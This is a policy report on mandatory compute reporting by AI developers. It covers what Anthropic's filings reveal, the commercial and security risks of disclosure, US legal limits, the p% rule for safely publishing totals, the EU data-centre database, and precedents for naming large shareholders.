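Published figures allow a partial estimate of the missing ones. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies an increase from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first-half costs leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter. About half of that went on short-term rentals, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

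Estimating how many chips the $9.8 billion paid for requires assuming an hourly price. At $2.50 per H100-hour, it would pay for 1.8 million H100-equivalents running all quarter. But Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million, combined with the first-half bill, implies a price closer to $1.73, at which the same money would pay for 2.6 million. Some of the money also went to things other than chips. So the prospectus shows clearly how fast Anthropic is growing, but it leaves the number of chips about as uncertain as satellite images and power records do.

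Suppliers have published some of what Anthropic left out. Anthropic's announcement of its April deal with Google and Broadcom referred only to "multiple gigawatts" (Anthropic, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom's filing gave the amount as about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, on top of one gigawatt arriving in 2026. The financial newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found a lease of roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky in a filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre company. It also found that CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but did not mention it in any of its SEC filings.

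Outsiders were less successful at estimating Anthropic's total commitments. The first public version left the total blank, so Tom's Hardware added up the named contracts and got $782–807 billion. A week later Anthropic gave the figure as $895.4 billion, and by 10 November it was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The two totals cover different things, so the gap of about 10% may understate the error. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's total excludes another $150–175 billion of deals without fixed dollar amounts. If those are mainly the AMD deal and the future deliveries of Google chips that Tom's Hardware included, the named contracts account for only about $637 billion, or 71% of the official figure. In that case, even a careful reading of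 public documents can miss more than a quarter of what a firm has agreed to buy.

### The commercial harms, field by field

Much is already public for one firm, so it is more useful to measure harm by what a filing would add. The durations in the table below are judgements, with reasons given after it.

| Harm | Fields that reveal it | How long they stay sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn when a model is coming | Planned dates and expected compute of a run | Until release, usually less than a year |
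| Rivals and customers learn a firm's costs | Total compute, its split by use, and spending | Two to four quarters |
| Suppliers gain bargaining power | Chips by type and supplier, contract end dates, planned sites | Until the firm signs the next contract, sometimes several years |
| Rivals learn a firm's research direction | Detailed compute allocation, training data, methods | One to two years |

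**Release dates.** If a developer reports that its largest run ever will end in October, a rival can guess that a new model will follow within months and bring forward its own release, cut prices, or persuade customers to wait. This harm ends when the model comes out. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so at its current pace some of this information is sensitive for only weeks. Abandoned runs are an exception. If a developer spends $500 million on a run and never releases the result, a public entry with a start date and no model reveals an expensive failure that outsiders might otherwise never hear about.

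**Cost structure.** A customer who knows how little it costs to serve a model can push for a discount, and a rival can judge how long the firm could survive a price war. Total compute and its split by use reveal much about these costs, especially alongside revenue. For Anthropic, most of the harm has already happened, because investors can see that it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A rival relying on the older figure would have been badly misled, so delaying disclosure by even a few quarters removes most of the information's value to rivals. OpenAI still has more to lose from prompt disclosure because it has put off its own share sale until 2027.

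**Bargaining with suppliers.** This is probably the most expensive of the four. A developer that rents 400,000 H100s from one cloud company at $2.50 an hour each pays about $8.8 billion a year. If its contract ends in June and the cloud company can see that it has no spare capacity elsewhere, the cloud company can hold out for a higher price. An extra 5% would cost the developer $440 million a year, over a thousand times the cost of filling in the forms, even on the generous estimate above.

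Public disclosure is most dangerous to a firm when its suppliers are also its rivals. In a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with compute while building competing models, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Each supplier knows its own contract with Anthropic, but a published list of chips by type and supplier would also show it how easily Anthropic could take its business elsewhere.

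Anthropic has already published facts that affect its bargaining position. It has disclosed that it may cancel its SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. It withheld details that would reveal unit prices, but readers can estimate them by dividing the $161.2 billion of rent under its Broadcom leases by Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts. This gives $46 billion per gigawatt, or $36 billion if the leases also cover the gigawatt arriving in 2026. That range is too wide to be much use in a negotiation, but an official capacity figure would narrow it.

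These facts can go out of date quickly, even under long contracts. In May 2026, SpaceX's prospectus valued its compute contract with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month, according to inter.capital, an investment site. By October the figure was about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Other terms stay current for much longer. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs until 2036, and a renewal date in 2033 will be as useful to a supplier in 2032 as it is now. For planned sites, landowners and power companies can raise their prices if they know who is buying, but only until the buyer signs.

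**Research direction.** Disclosing a broad split of compute use does little harm. A rival that learns a developer spends two-thirds of its compute bill on research, training and internal use still learns nothing about which methods are working. The general direction isn't much of a secret either, since thezvi reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. More detailed figures are more sensitive. If a developer moved 15% of its compute from ordinary training to a new category of experiment in one quarter, its rivals would want to know why, and might copy it. If algorithms continue to improve about threefold a year, a method that gives a threefold saving in compute gives about a year's lead, and rivals would probably have found something equivalent by the end of the second year.

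Together, these harms give firms a strong case against prompt, named publication of supplier details and run dates, but a much weaker case against telling a regulator, if the regulator can keep the information confidential.

### Sites and databases as targets

Keeping the locations of large data centres secret protects very little, because anyone can look up the 99 sites that Epoch AI has mapped. A more exact count of the chips inside would not help an attacker much.

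The valuable facts are those a satellite can't see: which building holds the weights of an important model, which developer rents it, and how the guards, networks and access controls work. With all of these, a foreign intelligence service would know which of the 99 sites to target and how to get in. Publishing them would be unsafe even after two years, because the building, its layout and often its security systems would still be there. They belong permanently in a confidential tier, preferably in a separate database from the chip counts.

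That database would be a target for attackers. Two intrusions into American regulators' systems, one involving market-sensitive information and the other security plans, illustrate the risk.

#### The SEC's filing system, 2016

EDGAR is the system through which companies send their reports to the SEC. In 2016, hackers got around its login controls and copied test filings, which companies submit to check that a document will upload correctly. Some of these filings contained real, unpublished earnings. According to federal prosecutors, one afternoon in May 2016 the hackers took a test filing six minutes after a company uploaded it. A trader working with them bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares before the market closed, and made more than $270,000 when the good results came out.

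The SEC found and fixed the flaw in 2016, but realised only in August 2017 that people might have traded on the stolen documents. Jay Clayton, then its chairman and now the head of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, disclosed the breach the following month. In January 2019 the SEC sued nine defendants, including a Ukrainian hacker, and alleged that the group had traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

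The breach also led the SEC to postpone, in December 2017, a requirement for investment funds to file monthly reports of their holdings through EDGAR. Larger fund groups instead had to keep the data in their own records and provide it on request. A compute regulator could likewise require firms to keep the most sensitive data themselves and provide it on request.

Compute filings had limited value to share traders while the leading independent developers were private, but that changed when Anthropic's shares began trading. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, excluding shares it has yet to issue. A notice that Anthropic's next large training run was six months late could move the price by several percent, and someone who stole the notice would have months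 to trade on it, compared with sometimes half an hour in the EDGAR case.

#### The chemical-facility tool, 2024

Chemical plants used CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool to list their hazardous substances and describe how they protected them. In January 2024, intruders broke into a remote-access device connected to the system and installed software that let them return several times over two days. They could have reached facilities' chemical inventories, vulnerability assessments and site security plans, and the personal details of people the government had vetted for links to terrorism.

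CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken any data. It had encrypted the information, and the intruders lacked the kind of access needed to get the keys. It still could not rule out unauthorised access, so in June 2024 it notified the plants and advised account holders to change any password they also used elsewhere.

The most avoidable part of the breach was the amount of data exposed. The tool still held years of submissions, although the law behind the chemical-security programme had expired in July 2023, six months before the intrusion. A compute regime could lapse just as suddenly, as the 2023 executive order did, so its statute should specify who would then delete the filings and by when. The breach is also awkward for SIIA's suggestion of a CISA portal as a model, since CISA had notified the chemical plants less than four months before SIIA sent its comments.

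The two breaches are reasons for a regulator to store less data, keep site security details separate from chip counts, and leave with the developer anything the regulator needs only in an emergency. They don't show that a regulator should refuse to collect compute data. Firms suffer breaches too, and the chip owners, cloud companies and investors who already hold parts of the same information are also vulnerable. Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus reached Reuters four weeks before the public version, and it could have come from any of the banks, law firms or investors involved.

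### What the law protects and what it permits

American law protects confidential filings well. The legal position of public tiers is less certain and depends heavily on what the government promises when it collects the data.

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would have kept every filing under the 2024 proposal confidential. It covers information that the President deems confidential or for which the firm requests confidential treatment. A wilful violation can bring up to a year in prison, but the maximum fine is $10,000, far less than one EDGAR trader made in a day.

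This suits a confidential tier well but is a serious obstacle to a public one. A regulator could not release a named figure after two years unless the President found that keeping it secret would harm national defence, so a government that wants delayed disclosure of named figures needs a new statute. Industry totals are easier to release, and the Commerce Department has long published industry studies that report survey answers only in aggregate.

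Freedom-of-information law lets anyone request federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. When firms had been required to supply commercial information, lower courts for decades let agencies withhold it only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or to impair the government's ability to collect such information. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop had taken in food stamps. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

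A firm's exact chip count would probably qualify for the exemption. Figures the firm has already published would not, so OpenAI could hardly claim the exemption for its year-end gigawatt figure, or Anthropic for its compute spending. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency may withhold a record only if it also reasonably foresees harm from releasing it, and courts have not fully settled what that means for commercial information. The trade bodies' request for an explicit exemption was therefore sensible. A new statute can provide one, but since 2009 Congress has required such statutes to cite the relevant paragraph of the freedom-of-information law.

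The exemption lets an agency refuse a request, but Congress can still order publication. A regulator should therefore mark each field on the form as either permanently confidential or due for release on a stated date, and promise confidentiality only for what it intends to keep confidential.

**The Takings Clause** of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given the government health and safety data to register its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let firms mark such data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the data would stay confidential. The court held that disclosing data submitted in that period could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it knew the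 new terms and chose to register its products anyway.

The case poses no real problem for a confidential tier, as long as the regulator doesn't pass the data to a firm's competitors. For a public tier, the release schedule has to be in the law before firms file. A statute passed in 2027 could provide that every holding will become public after two years. Publishing the answers firms gave to the 2024 survey would be much harder to defend legally, because firms gave them under a promise of confidentiality.

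Advance notice alone may not be enough. In exchange for its secrets, Monsanto received permission to sell a regulated product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as that kind of government benefit. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public, even though the tobacco companies knew the terms. Nobody currently needs a licence to train an AI model, so a developer could argue that it gets nothing in exchange for its secrets. That argument would be strong for a detailed list of chips and suppliers, but weaker for a rounded total that outsiders have already estimated and that has lost most of its commercial value by the time it is published.

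The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. The most relevant pending case is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*. xAI bases its challenge on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

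On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). Mondaq notes that the judge did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and at a hearing on 18 November the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case. They cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

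The case concerns publication, so a win for xAI would not directly threaten confidential filings, but it would make any state law requiring developers to post compute figures much riskier. A loss for xAI would help California most, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief against xAI's First Amendment claim, argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

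A requirement to disclose compute figures is probably easier to defend in court than most disclosure requirements. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been more lenient when the government requires a business to state purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products or services. The number of chips a firm holds is clearly factual, but it is less clear that this total counts as information about a product.

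Compute allocation is harder to disclose publicly. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably gone too far in requiring social-media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A rule that made developers publicly classify their work as "safety research" or "capabilities research" would be open to a similar objection. It would be safer to publish only how much compute goes to serving customers and how much to everything else, and a regulator could keep the finer categories in the confidential tier.

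## Publishing totals without exposing single firms

An industry total carries less legal risk than any other compute figure a regulator could publish, but it can still reveal a single firm's holdings. If two firms hold nearly all the chips in a total, each can subtract its own holdings to estimate the other's. American financial regulators already publish totals from confidential filings, though with far more filers than a compute regulator would have.

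### Three financial systems

The CFTC, the US futures regulator, publishes its Commitments of Traders report every Friday at 3:30 pm Eastern time. The report breaks down the futures contracts open on Tuesday by type of trader, such as swap dealers and investment funds. Brokers, exchanges and clearing firms submit the position data on Wednesday morning, so staff have about two days to check and correct it. According to the CFTC's *Commitments of Traders (COT) Reports Descriptions*, each weekly report covers only markets in which 20 or more traders hold positions at or above the reporting level.

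The Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its 2024 thresholds, so a 20-firm minimum would have ruled out publishing any total. But the CFTC has also set a precedent for a five-firm minimum. Its monthly Bank Participation Report includes every market where at least five banks hold reportable positions, according to the CFTC's *Explanatory Notes*.

Within a market, the weekly report gives small groups of traders little protection. When a category has fewer than four active traders, the CFTC hides the number of traders but still publishes the size of their positions. In one example from its guidance, investment funds held 5,762 lots of ethane and the trader count was withheld. A fund with 3,000 of those lots would know that one or two others held the remaining 2,762. If there was only one other, that figure would be its exact position, though the first fund couldn't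 be sure of this. A futures position can change within days, but a compute holding usually lasts long enough for a rival to confirm such a guess from other sources.

The longer version of the report also gives the combined shares of the four and eight largest traders. A compute regulator should not copy this. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to 6.12 million H100-equivalents, and the top four account for 90% of that. If a regulator published those two figures, anyone could work out that the fifth developer, SpaceXAI, had about 612,000.

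The SEC handles private fund data more slowly and cautiously. According to its *Private Fund Statistics*, investment advisers registered with the SEC must file Form PF if they manage at least $150 million in private funds. Advisers must file more detailed reports every quarter if they manage at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds, or $1 billion in liquidity and money-market funds combined. Those with at least $2 billion in private equity must file more detailed reports every year.

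The SEC has told Congress that its staff use the filings to study funds' trading strategies and exposure to market events. The public gets a quarterly report, *Private Funds Statistics*, in which staff anonymise, aggregate, round or mask the data so that nobody can identify a filer. The edition for the first quarter of 2025 used filings received up to 13 November, more than seven months after the quarter ended. The gap was about five and a half months in a later edition quoted by Crane Data, which covers money-market funds.

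Form PF is in force, but its requirements are changing. The SEC's 2023 amendments are in effect, and the SEC and CFTC adopted more in 2024, according to the law firm Davis Polk. On 20 April 2026 the two agencies proposed to remove some of the requirements. The SEC says the proposal would also change the size thresholds, but that quarterly data would still cover a substantial portion of hedge-fund assets. AIMA, a hedge-fund trade body, said it was unclear what would happen to requirements due on 1 October 2026.

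Changing a threshold also changes any total based on it. If the threshold for full compute filings doubled every January, firms would drop out of the total each year, and the total could fall while the industry grew. A regulator could avoid this by asking each firm on the annual registration form how much compute it holds, then adding up the answers. If the registration threshold were 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 40 firms would contribute to the total, twice the CFTC's minimum.

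The SEC has also designed a system for reporting short positions, which are bets that a share price will fall, but has not started it. Investment managers would report short positions above $10 million or 2.5% of a company's shares at the end of each month, along with their net activity on each settlement date, according to ACA Global's *The SEC Postpones Reg SHO Amendments*. They would file confidentially on Form SHO, and the SEC would publish the totals, according to Proskauer's *SEC Again Extends Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules Compliance Deadlines*. Because the totals would cover individual companies, some could come from a single manager and reveal that manager's position without its name. The UK is also moving from named short positions to totals.

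Industry groups challenged the rule, and on 25 August 2025 a federal appeals court sent it back to the SEC because the agency had not assessed the combined economic effect of this rule and a securities-lending rule adopted the same day. On 3 December the SEC extended the exemption from reporting to 2 January 2028, so the first filings are due on 14 February 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO Compliance Date Further Extended to 2028* (2025). The rule may change before then, since the SEC said it might propose amendments, according to JD Supra's *SEC provides two-year extension on short sale reporting and securities lending compliance*. A compute regulator that plans to adopt separate rules on reporting and auditing should estimate their combined cost from the start.

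### When a total is safe to publish

Statistical agencies have standard tests for whether a total reveals too much about one contributor. The simplest requires a minimum number of contributors, often three, because with only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exactly. But this test ignores the contributors' sizes. If eight of ten firms contribute almost nothing, the total protects the other two hardly better than a total for those two alone.

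A dominance limit takes the firms' sizes into account. For example, an agency might withhold any total in which the two largest firms hold more than 85% of the computing power. This protects firms well but also blocks some harmless totals. If three firms hold 50, 36 and 14 units, the two largest have 86%, so the agency would withhold the total. Yet if the total were published, the second firm could subtract its own 36 from 100 and get 64, which overstates the largest firm's holding by 28%.

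The p% rule tests the size of that error directly. After the second-largest firm subtracts its own holding, what remains is the largest firm's holding plus everything the smaller firms hold. Its estimate of the largest is therefore too high by exactly the smaller firms' combined holdings. The agency chooses a percentage, p, and treats a total as unsafe if

total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest.

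The table applies the rule to two totals with p set at 15. One unit stands for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| | National total | Regional total |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' holdings | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 40, 30, 3 |
| Total | 100 | 73 |
| Remainder without the two largest | 30 | 3 |
| 15% of the largest | 6 | 6 |
| Second firm's estimate of the largest | 70 | 43 |
| Error in that estimate | 75% | 7.5% |
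| Result | Safe | Unsafe |

The regional total has three contributors, so a minimum of three would have allowed its publication. The p% rule only has to test how closely the second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's figure. For any other pair, the remaining firms' unknown total is at least as large and the firm being estimated is no larger, so the percentage error is the same or greater.

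The rule assumes that the second firm knows nothing about the smaller ones. This is unrealistic in AI, because Epoch AI publishes estimates and cloud companies know how many chips their customers rent. In the national example, the second firm might estimate the smaller firms' combined 30 to within 20%, or 6 units. It could then subtract that estimate from the total, along with its own holdings, and estimate the largest firm's 40 to within 6 units. That is an error of 15%, which puts a total that had passed easily right at the limit. An agency can allow for this by counting only the uncertain part of the smaller holdings, which here is 6 instead of 30.

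Even on this stricter test, a single total for the five leading developers looks safe, although the CFTC requires four times as many contributors for its weekly report. If Epoch AI's estimates were the true figures, Google DeepMind would be the second largest and could subtract its own 1.58 million H100-equivalents from the total of 6.12 million. To work out OpenAI's 1.74 million, it would also have to estimate the 2.80 million held by Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI. If it could estimate that to within 25%, it would know OpenAI's figure only to within 0.70 million, or 40%. Epoch AI's published range for OpenAI is already narrower than that, so rivals would learn almost nothing new about OpenAI from the total.

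A p of about 30 would be more appropriate than 15, because outsiders can already estimate OpenAI's compute to within about 28%. A total that only narrowly passed at p = 15 could give OpenAI's rivals a better estimate than they have now.

More detailed breakdowns are riskier than the national total. A total for Google's own chips would probably cover mostly chips used by Google and Anthropic, and a total for one American state might cover only a single site.

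### Subtracting one total from another

Two totals can each pass the test and still expose a firm when somebody compares them. Suppose that, three months after the national example, the largest firm has opened a new cluster of 12 units, or 120,000 H100-equivalents, and no other firm's holding has changed. The largest holding rises from 40 to 52 and the total from 100 to 112. The new total passes, with a remainder of 30 against a limit of 7.8, but anyone can subtract 100 from 112 to get the exact size of the new cluster. The owner may not be hard to identify either, since outsiders already track sites of that size.

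The regulator should therefore apply the p% rule to the changes as well as the totals. Here the changes are 12, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Removing the two largest leaves 0, so the total change is unsafe to publish. If three of the other firms had added 3, 1 and 1, the total change would have passed narrowly, with a remainder of 2 against a minimum of 1.8.

Firms joining or leaving the group cause the same problem. The CFTC attributes sudden changes in its categories to traders that enter the market, leave it or change their main business. Outsiders may not know which trader was responsible when a market has 20 or more, but they probably would know which firm was responsible in a group of eight AI firms.

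Correcting a published total can also expose a single firm. If the regulator reissues last quarter's total because one firm corrected its filing, the difference between the two versions is the size of that firm's mistake. The CFTC never updates its historical data, whereas the SEC publishes updated history with its private-fund statistics. The CFTC's practice is safer for compute, and the regulator could say in the next release that the old figure was wrong without giving the size of the error.

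Readers can also find a withheld regional figure by subtracting the published regions from the national total. If a country has 150 units and the regulator publishes 47 for the west and 30 for the south but withholds the east, anyone can work out that the east has 73. To hide that figure, the regulator would have to withhold a second region.

The table compares remedies for the quarter in which the total rose from 100 to 112. It assumes that no firm reduced its holding.

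| Remedy | What the regulator publishes | What readers can infer about the new cluster | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, then 112 | Exactly 12 | Exposes the firm |
| Wider category, adding firms whose holdings rose from 60 to 69 | 160, then 181 | At most 21 | Less detail |
| Ranges 25 units wide | 100–125 both times | Less than 25 | No visible growth until the total crosses a boundary |
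| Rounding to the nearest 10 | 100, then 110 | Less than 20 | Small changes disappear or look larger than they were |
| Suppression | 100, then nothing | Nothing until the next total | The gap itself suggests that one firm made a large change |
| Annual release, with the five firms growing by 20, 12, 8, 5 and 2 over the year | 100, then 147 | At most 47 | Figures up to a year old |

Suppression is the weakest remedy because, if no other firm adds chips in the following quarter, the next total will be 112 and readers will learn the size of the cluster. Widening the category helps only if the firms it brings in are also adding chips.

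Rounding hides small clusters better than large ones. If a regulator rounded a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents to the nearest 100,000, the difference between two rounded totals could be wrong by up to 100,000. That is 40% of a cluster the size of the Denton site, but only 7% of one the size of Colossus 2.

Annual release probably offers the best balance between protecting firms and informing the public. Most large developers expand over a year, so the change in the total combines their growth, and one figure a year is enough for the public to follow the industry's growth reasonably well. California's SB 53 and the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint also provide for annual aggregate reports. A regulator could round the annual figure and commit in advance to publishing a range if the year's change fails the p% test. If officials instead chose a remedy each year, firms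 would lobby over it.

### The EU's database of data-centre energy use

The EU's database of data centres' energy use already combines site-by-site reports with public totals. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report on every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. That is enough power for about 460 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later reports are due by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. Operators report each site's name, owner, operator and location, its energy and water use, and the capacity of its servers.

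The public can see the number of reporting data centres, their distribution by size, their total installed power, their energy and water use, and their average efficiency for each member state and the EU as a whole. The Commission can read every site's report, and a national government can read those from its own territory, but both must keep them confidential. The regulation does not include server capacity, the figure closest to compute, among the published totals, so it remains secret even for the EU as a whole. The method for calculating server capacity also seems to suit ordinary processors better than AI chips. The largest size category covers every site above 10 megawatts, so it doesn't distinguish a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents from one with a million.

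The database protects individual sites poorly by the standards of the p% rule. The Commission publishes averages for a type or size of data centre within a country only if at least three sites contribute, but the regulation states no minimum for a country's totals. If only one data centre in a country reports, the national energy figure is that site's figure. The minimum for averages also applies to sites rather than companies, so three sites belonging to one operator meet it.

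There is also no dominance limit, although the Commission weights its averages by energy use. One of those averages is for power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If three sites use 90, 5 and 5 gigawatt-hours and have PUEs of 1.20, 1.50 and 1.50, the published average is 1.23, very close to the largest site's 1.20.

#### How complete and reliable the returns were

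*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, reports that about 770 data centres submitted data in the first round, or 36% of those that should have. The European Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. The Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU*, written by consultants, lists 335 reporting sites in Germany out of an estimated 529, so participation there was well above the EU average.

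With so many sites missing, changes in the published totals are hard to interpret. If participation rose from 36% to 50% and the new sites were of typical size, reported energy use would rise by 39% even if nobody had built anything. A compute regulator would need to publish the number of filers beside every total, and preferably its estimate of how many firms had failed to file.

Totals also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In the consultants' assessment, the average site had 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, which would use about 150 gigawatt-hours a year at full load. But the reported average use was only 15.5 gigawatt-hours, about a tenth of that. The medians imply about half of full-load use, which is more believable. A few operators probably entered their power in the wrong unit, and the consultants suspected a similar mistake in one of their other averages.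 If the site figures were public, a competitor or local journalist might spot the error, but now only officials and their contractors can trace it to a site.

After signing a confidentiality declaration, those consultants received selected non-public figures for data centres, with the names and exact locations removed. This intermediate tier is useful when there are 770 entries. It would not work for the largest compute holders, because anyone who follows the industry would recognise a developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

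#### The dispute over secrecy

The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, already provided for publishing data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed adding a clause that would classify all information about individual sites as commercially confidential and let authorities refuse freedom-of-information requests. Schmidt and Joyner found that the Commission adopted the clause almost word for word, and AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* sets the two texts side by side. In early 2025, a senior Commission figure reminded national authorities that they were obliged to keep the data confidential.

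Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, said authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal.

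The clause is also in tension with the directive that created the reporting duty, which tells member states to make operators publish much of the same information about each site, apart from trade secrets. EUDCA, which represents the data-centre industry, calls the two approaches hard to reconcile and says the decision is up to each member state. A compute statute should avoid this problem by stating, for every field, what the regulator may release and what the firm must publish itself.

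According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, Commission officials feared that operators would stop reporting if their site data became public. It is still unclear whether they were right. Almost two-thirds of eligible sites did not report in the first round even though the law promised secrecy, so fear of publicity can't be the only reason operators don't report. But confidentiality concerns compromised the second round in 2025, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026).

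Part of the problem may be that operators depend on their customers for some figures. Colocation operators, which house and power customers' servers, have had trouble getting figures that tenants consider sensitive, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026). A regulator's promise of secrecy does not help a tenant that wants to keep its figures from the operator. Compute rules can avoid this by having chip owners, cloud companies and developers each file directly with the regulator.

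The legal objection applies only partly to compute. A chip count is not obviously environmental information, but a site's electricity use may well be. A European compute regulator that collected power figures should therefore expect requests to disclose them.

On 21 September 2026 the Commission published a further regulation that would make some results public for individual sites. The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) reports that the database would issue each data centre a label every year, starting by 15 August 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected within two months. The label would grade a site's energy and water efficiency from A to G, and other information would remain confidential. Both grades measure use relative to the computing equipment's energy consumption, so people could compare two sites' efficiency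 without the grades revealing either site's size.

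## Deciding which facts to publish under a firm's name

People can learn from an industry total that AI firms tripled their compute in a year, but they need figures for named firms to learn which one was responsible. Financial regulators have long named the largest shareholders of listed companies, and since 2012 the EU has also named large short sellers. Their experience supports publishing a short list of simple facts under firms' names. The best candidate is the fact that a firm has trained a model above the reporting threshold.

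### What a name adds, and what it costs

People can hold a firm to its promises only if they can see what that firm did. Suppose a developer promises not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP until it has better security. An industry total won't show whether the developer kept its promise, and neither will a list of runs that leaves out the firms' names.

Publishing names also lets outsiders check the figures. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the lab reported 580,000 and the regulator published that figure under the lab's name, researchers would notice at once that it was far too low, and a rival or supplier might too. If the regulator published only a total for five developers, the same error would make the total about 16% too low, and outsiders could easily attribute the gap to their own estimates.

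Finally, publishing figures by name puts pressure on outliers. If seven firms of equal size each devote 11% of their compute to safety research and an eighth devotes 3%, outsiders who see only the 10% average can't tell that one firm is far below the rest. The pressure works only when people agree on which direction is bad. A firm with an unusually large number of chips has done nothing wrong and may enjoy the publicity, so pressure on outliers is a weak reason to publish chip counts by name.

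The main drawbacks of naming a firm are that it can harm the firm commercially and that a regulator can't withdraw the name once it is out. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Model Registries* that shared data could encourage developers to rush to be first to a milestone and neglect safety. Topping a public ranking by compute would be an obvious milestone. Firms may also change their behaviour to avoid being named, and there is good evidence on this from the stock market.

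### Naming large shareholders

In the United States, anyone who beneficially owns more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must file a public report under their own name. Beneficial ownership means the power to vote or sell the shares, directly or through someone else. The filings are meant to notify the market of significant acquisitions and possible changes of control, according to JD Supra's *Final Rules Issued Amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G*.

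An investor who wants to influence control of the company files Schedule 13D, stating where the money came from and what the investor plans to do. Investors who bought without the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control may qualify for the shorter Schedule 13G, as A&O Shearman's *The SEC adopts amendments to beneficial ownership reporting requirements* explains. In 2023 the SEC shortened both forms' deadlines, some of which dated from 1968. The table combines the SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* with Ballard Spahr's *SEC Modernizes Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* (2023).

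| Holder of more than 5% | Form | Old deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor seeking influence over control | 13D | 10 days after passing 5% | Five business days after passing 5% |
| Passive investor | 13G | 10 days after passing 5% | Five business days after passing 5% |
| Institution, such as a fund or bank, buying in the ordinary course of business | 13G | 45 days after the end of the year | 45 days after the end of the quarter |

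The change affected institutions most. A fund that passed 5% on 10 January and kept its shares could previously wait until mid-February of the following year to report, about 13 months later. It now has until mid-May of the same year. An institution that passes 10% must report within five business days of the end of that month. A 13D filer must update its filing within two business days of a material change, while a 13G filer normally has until 45 days after the end of the quarter in which the change happened.

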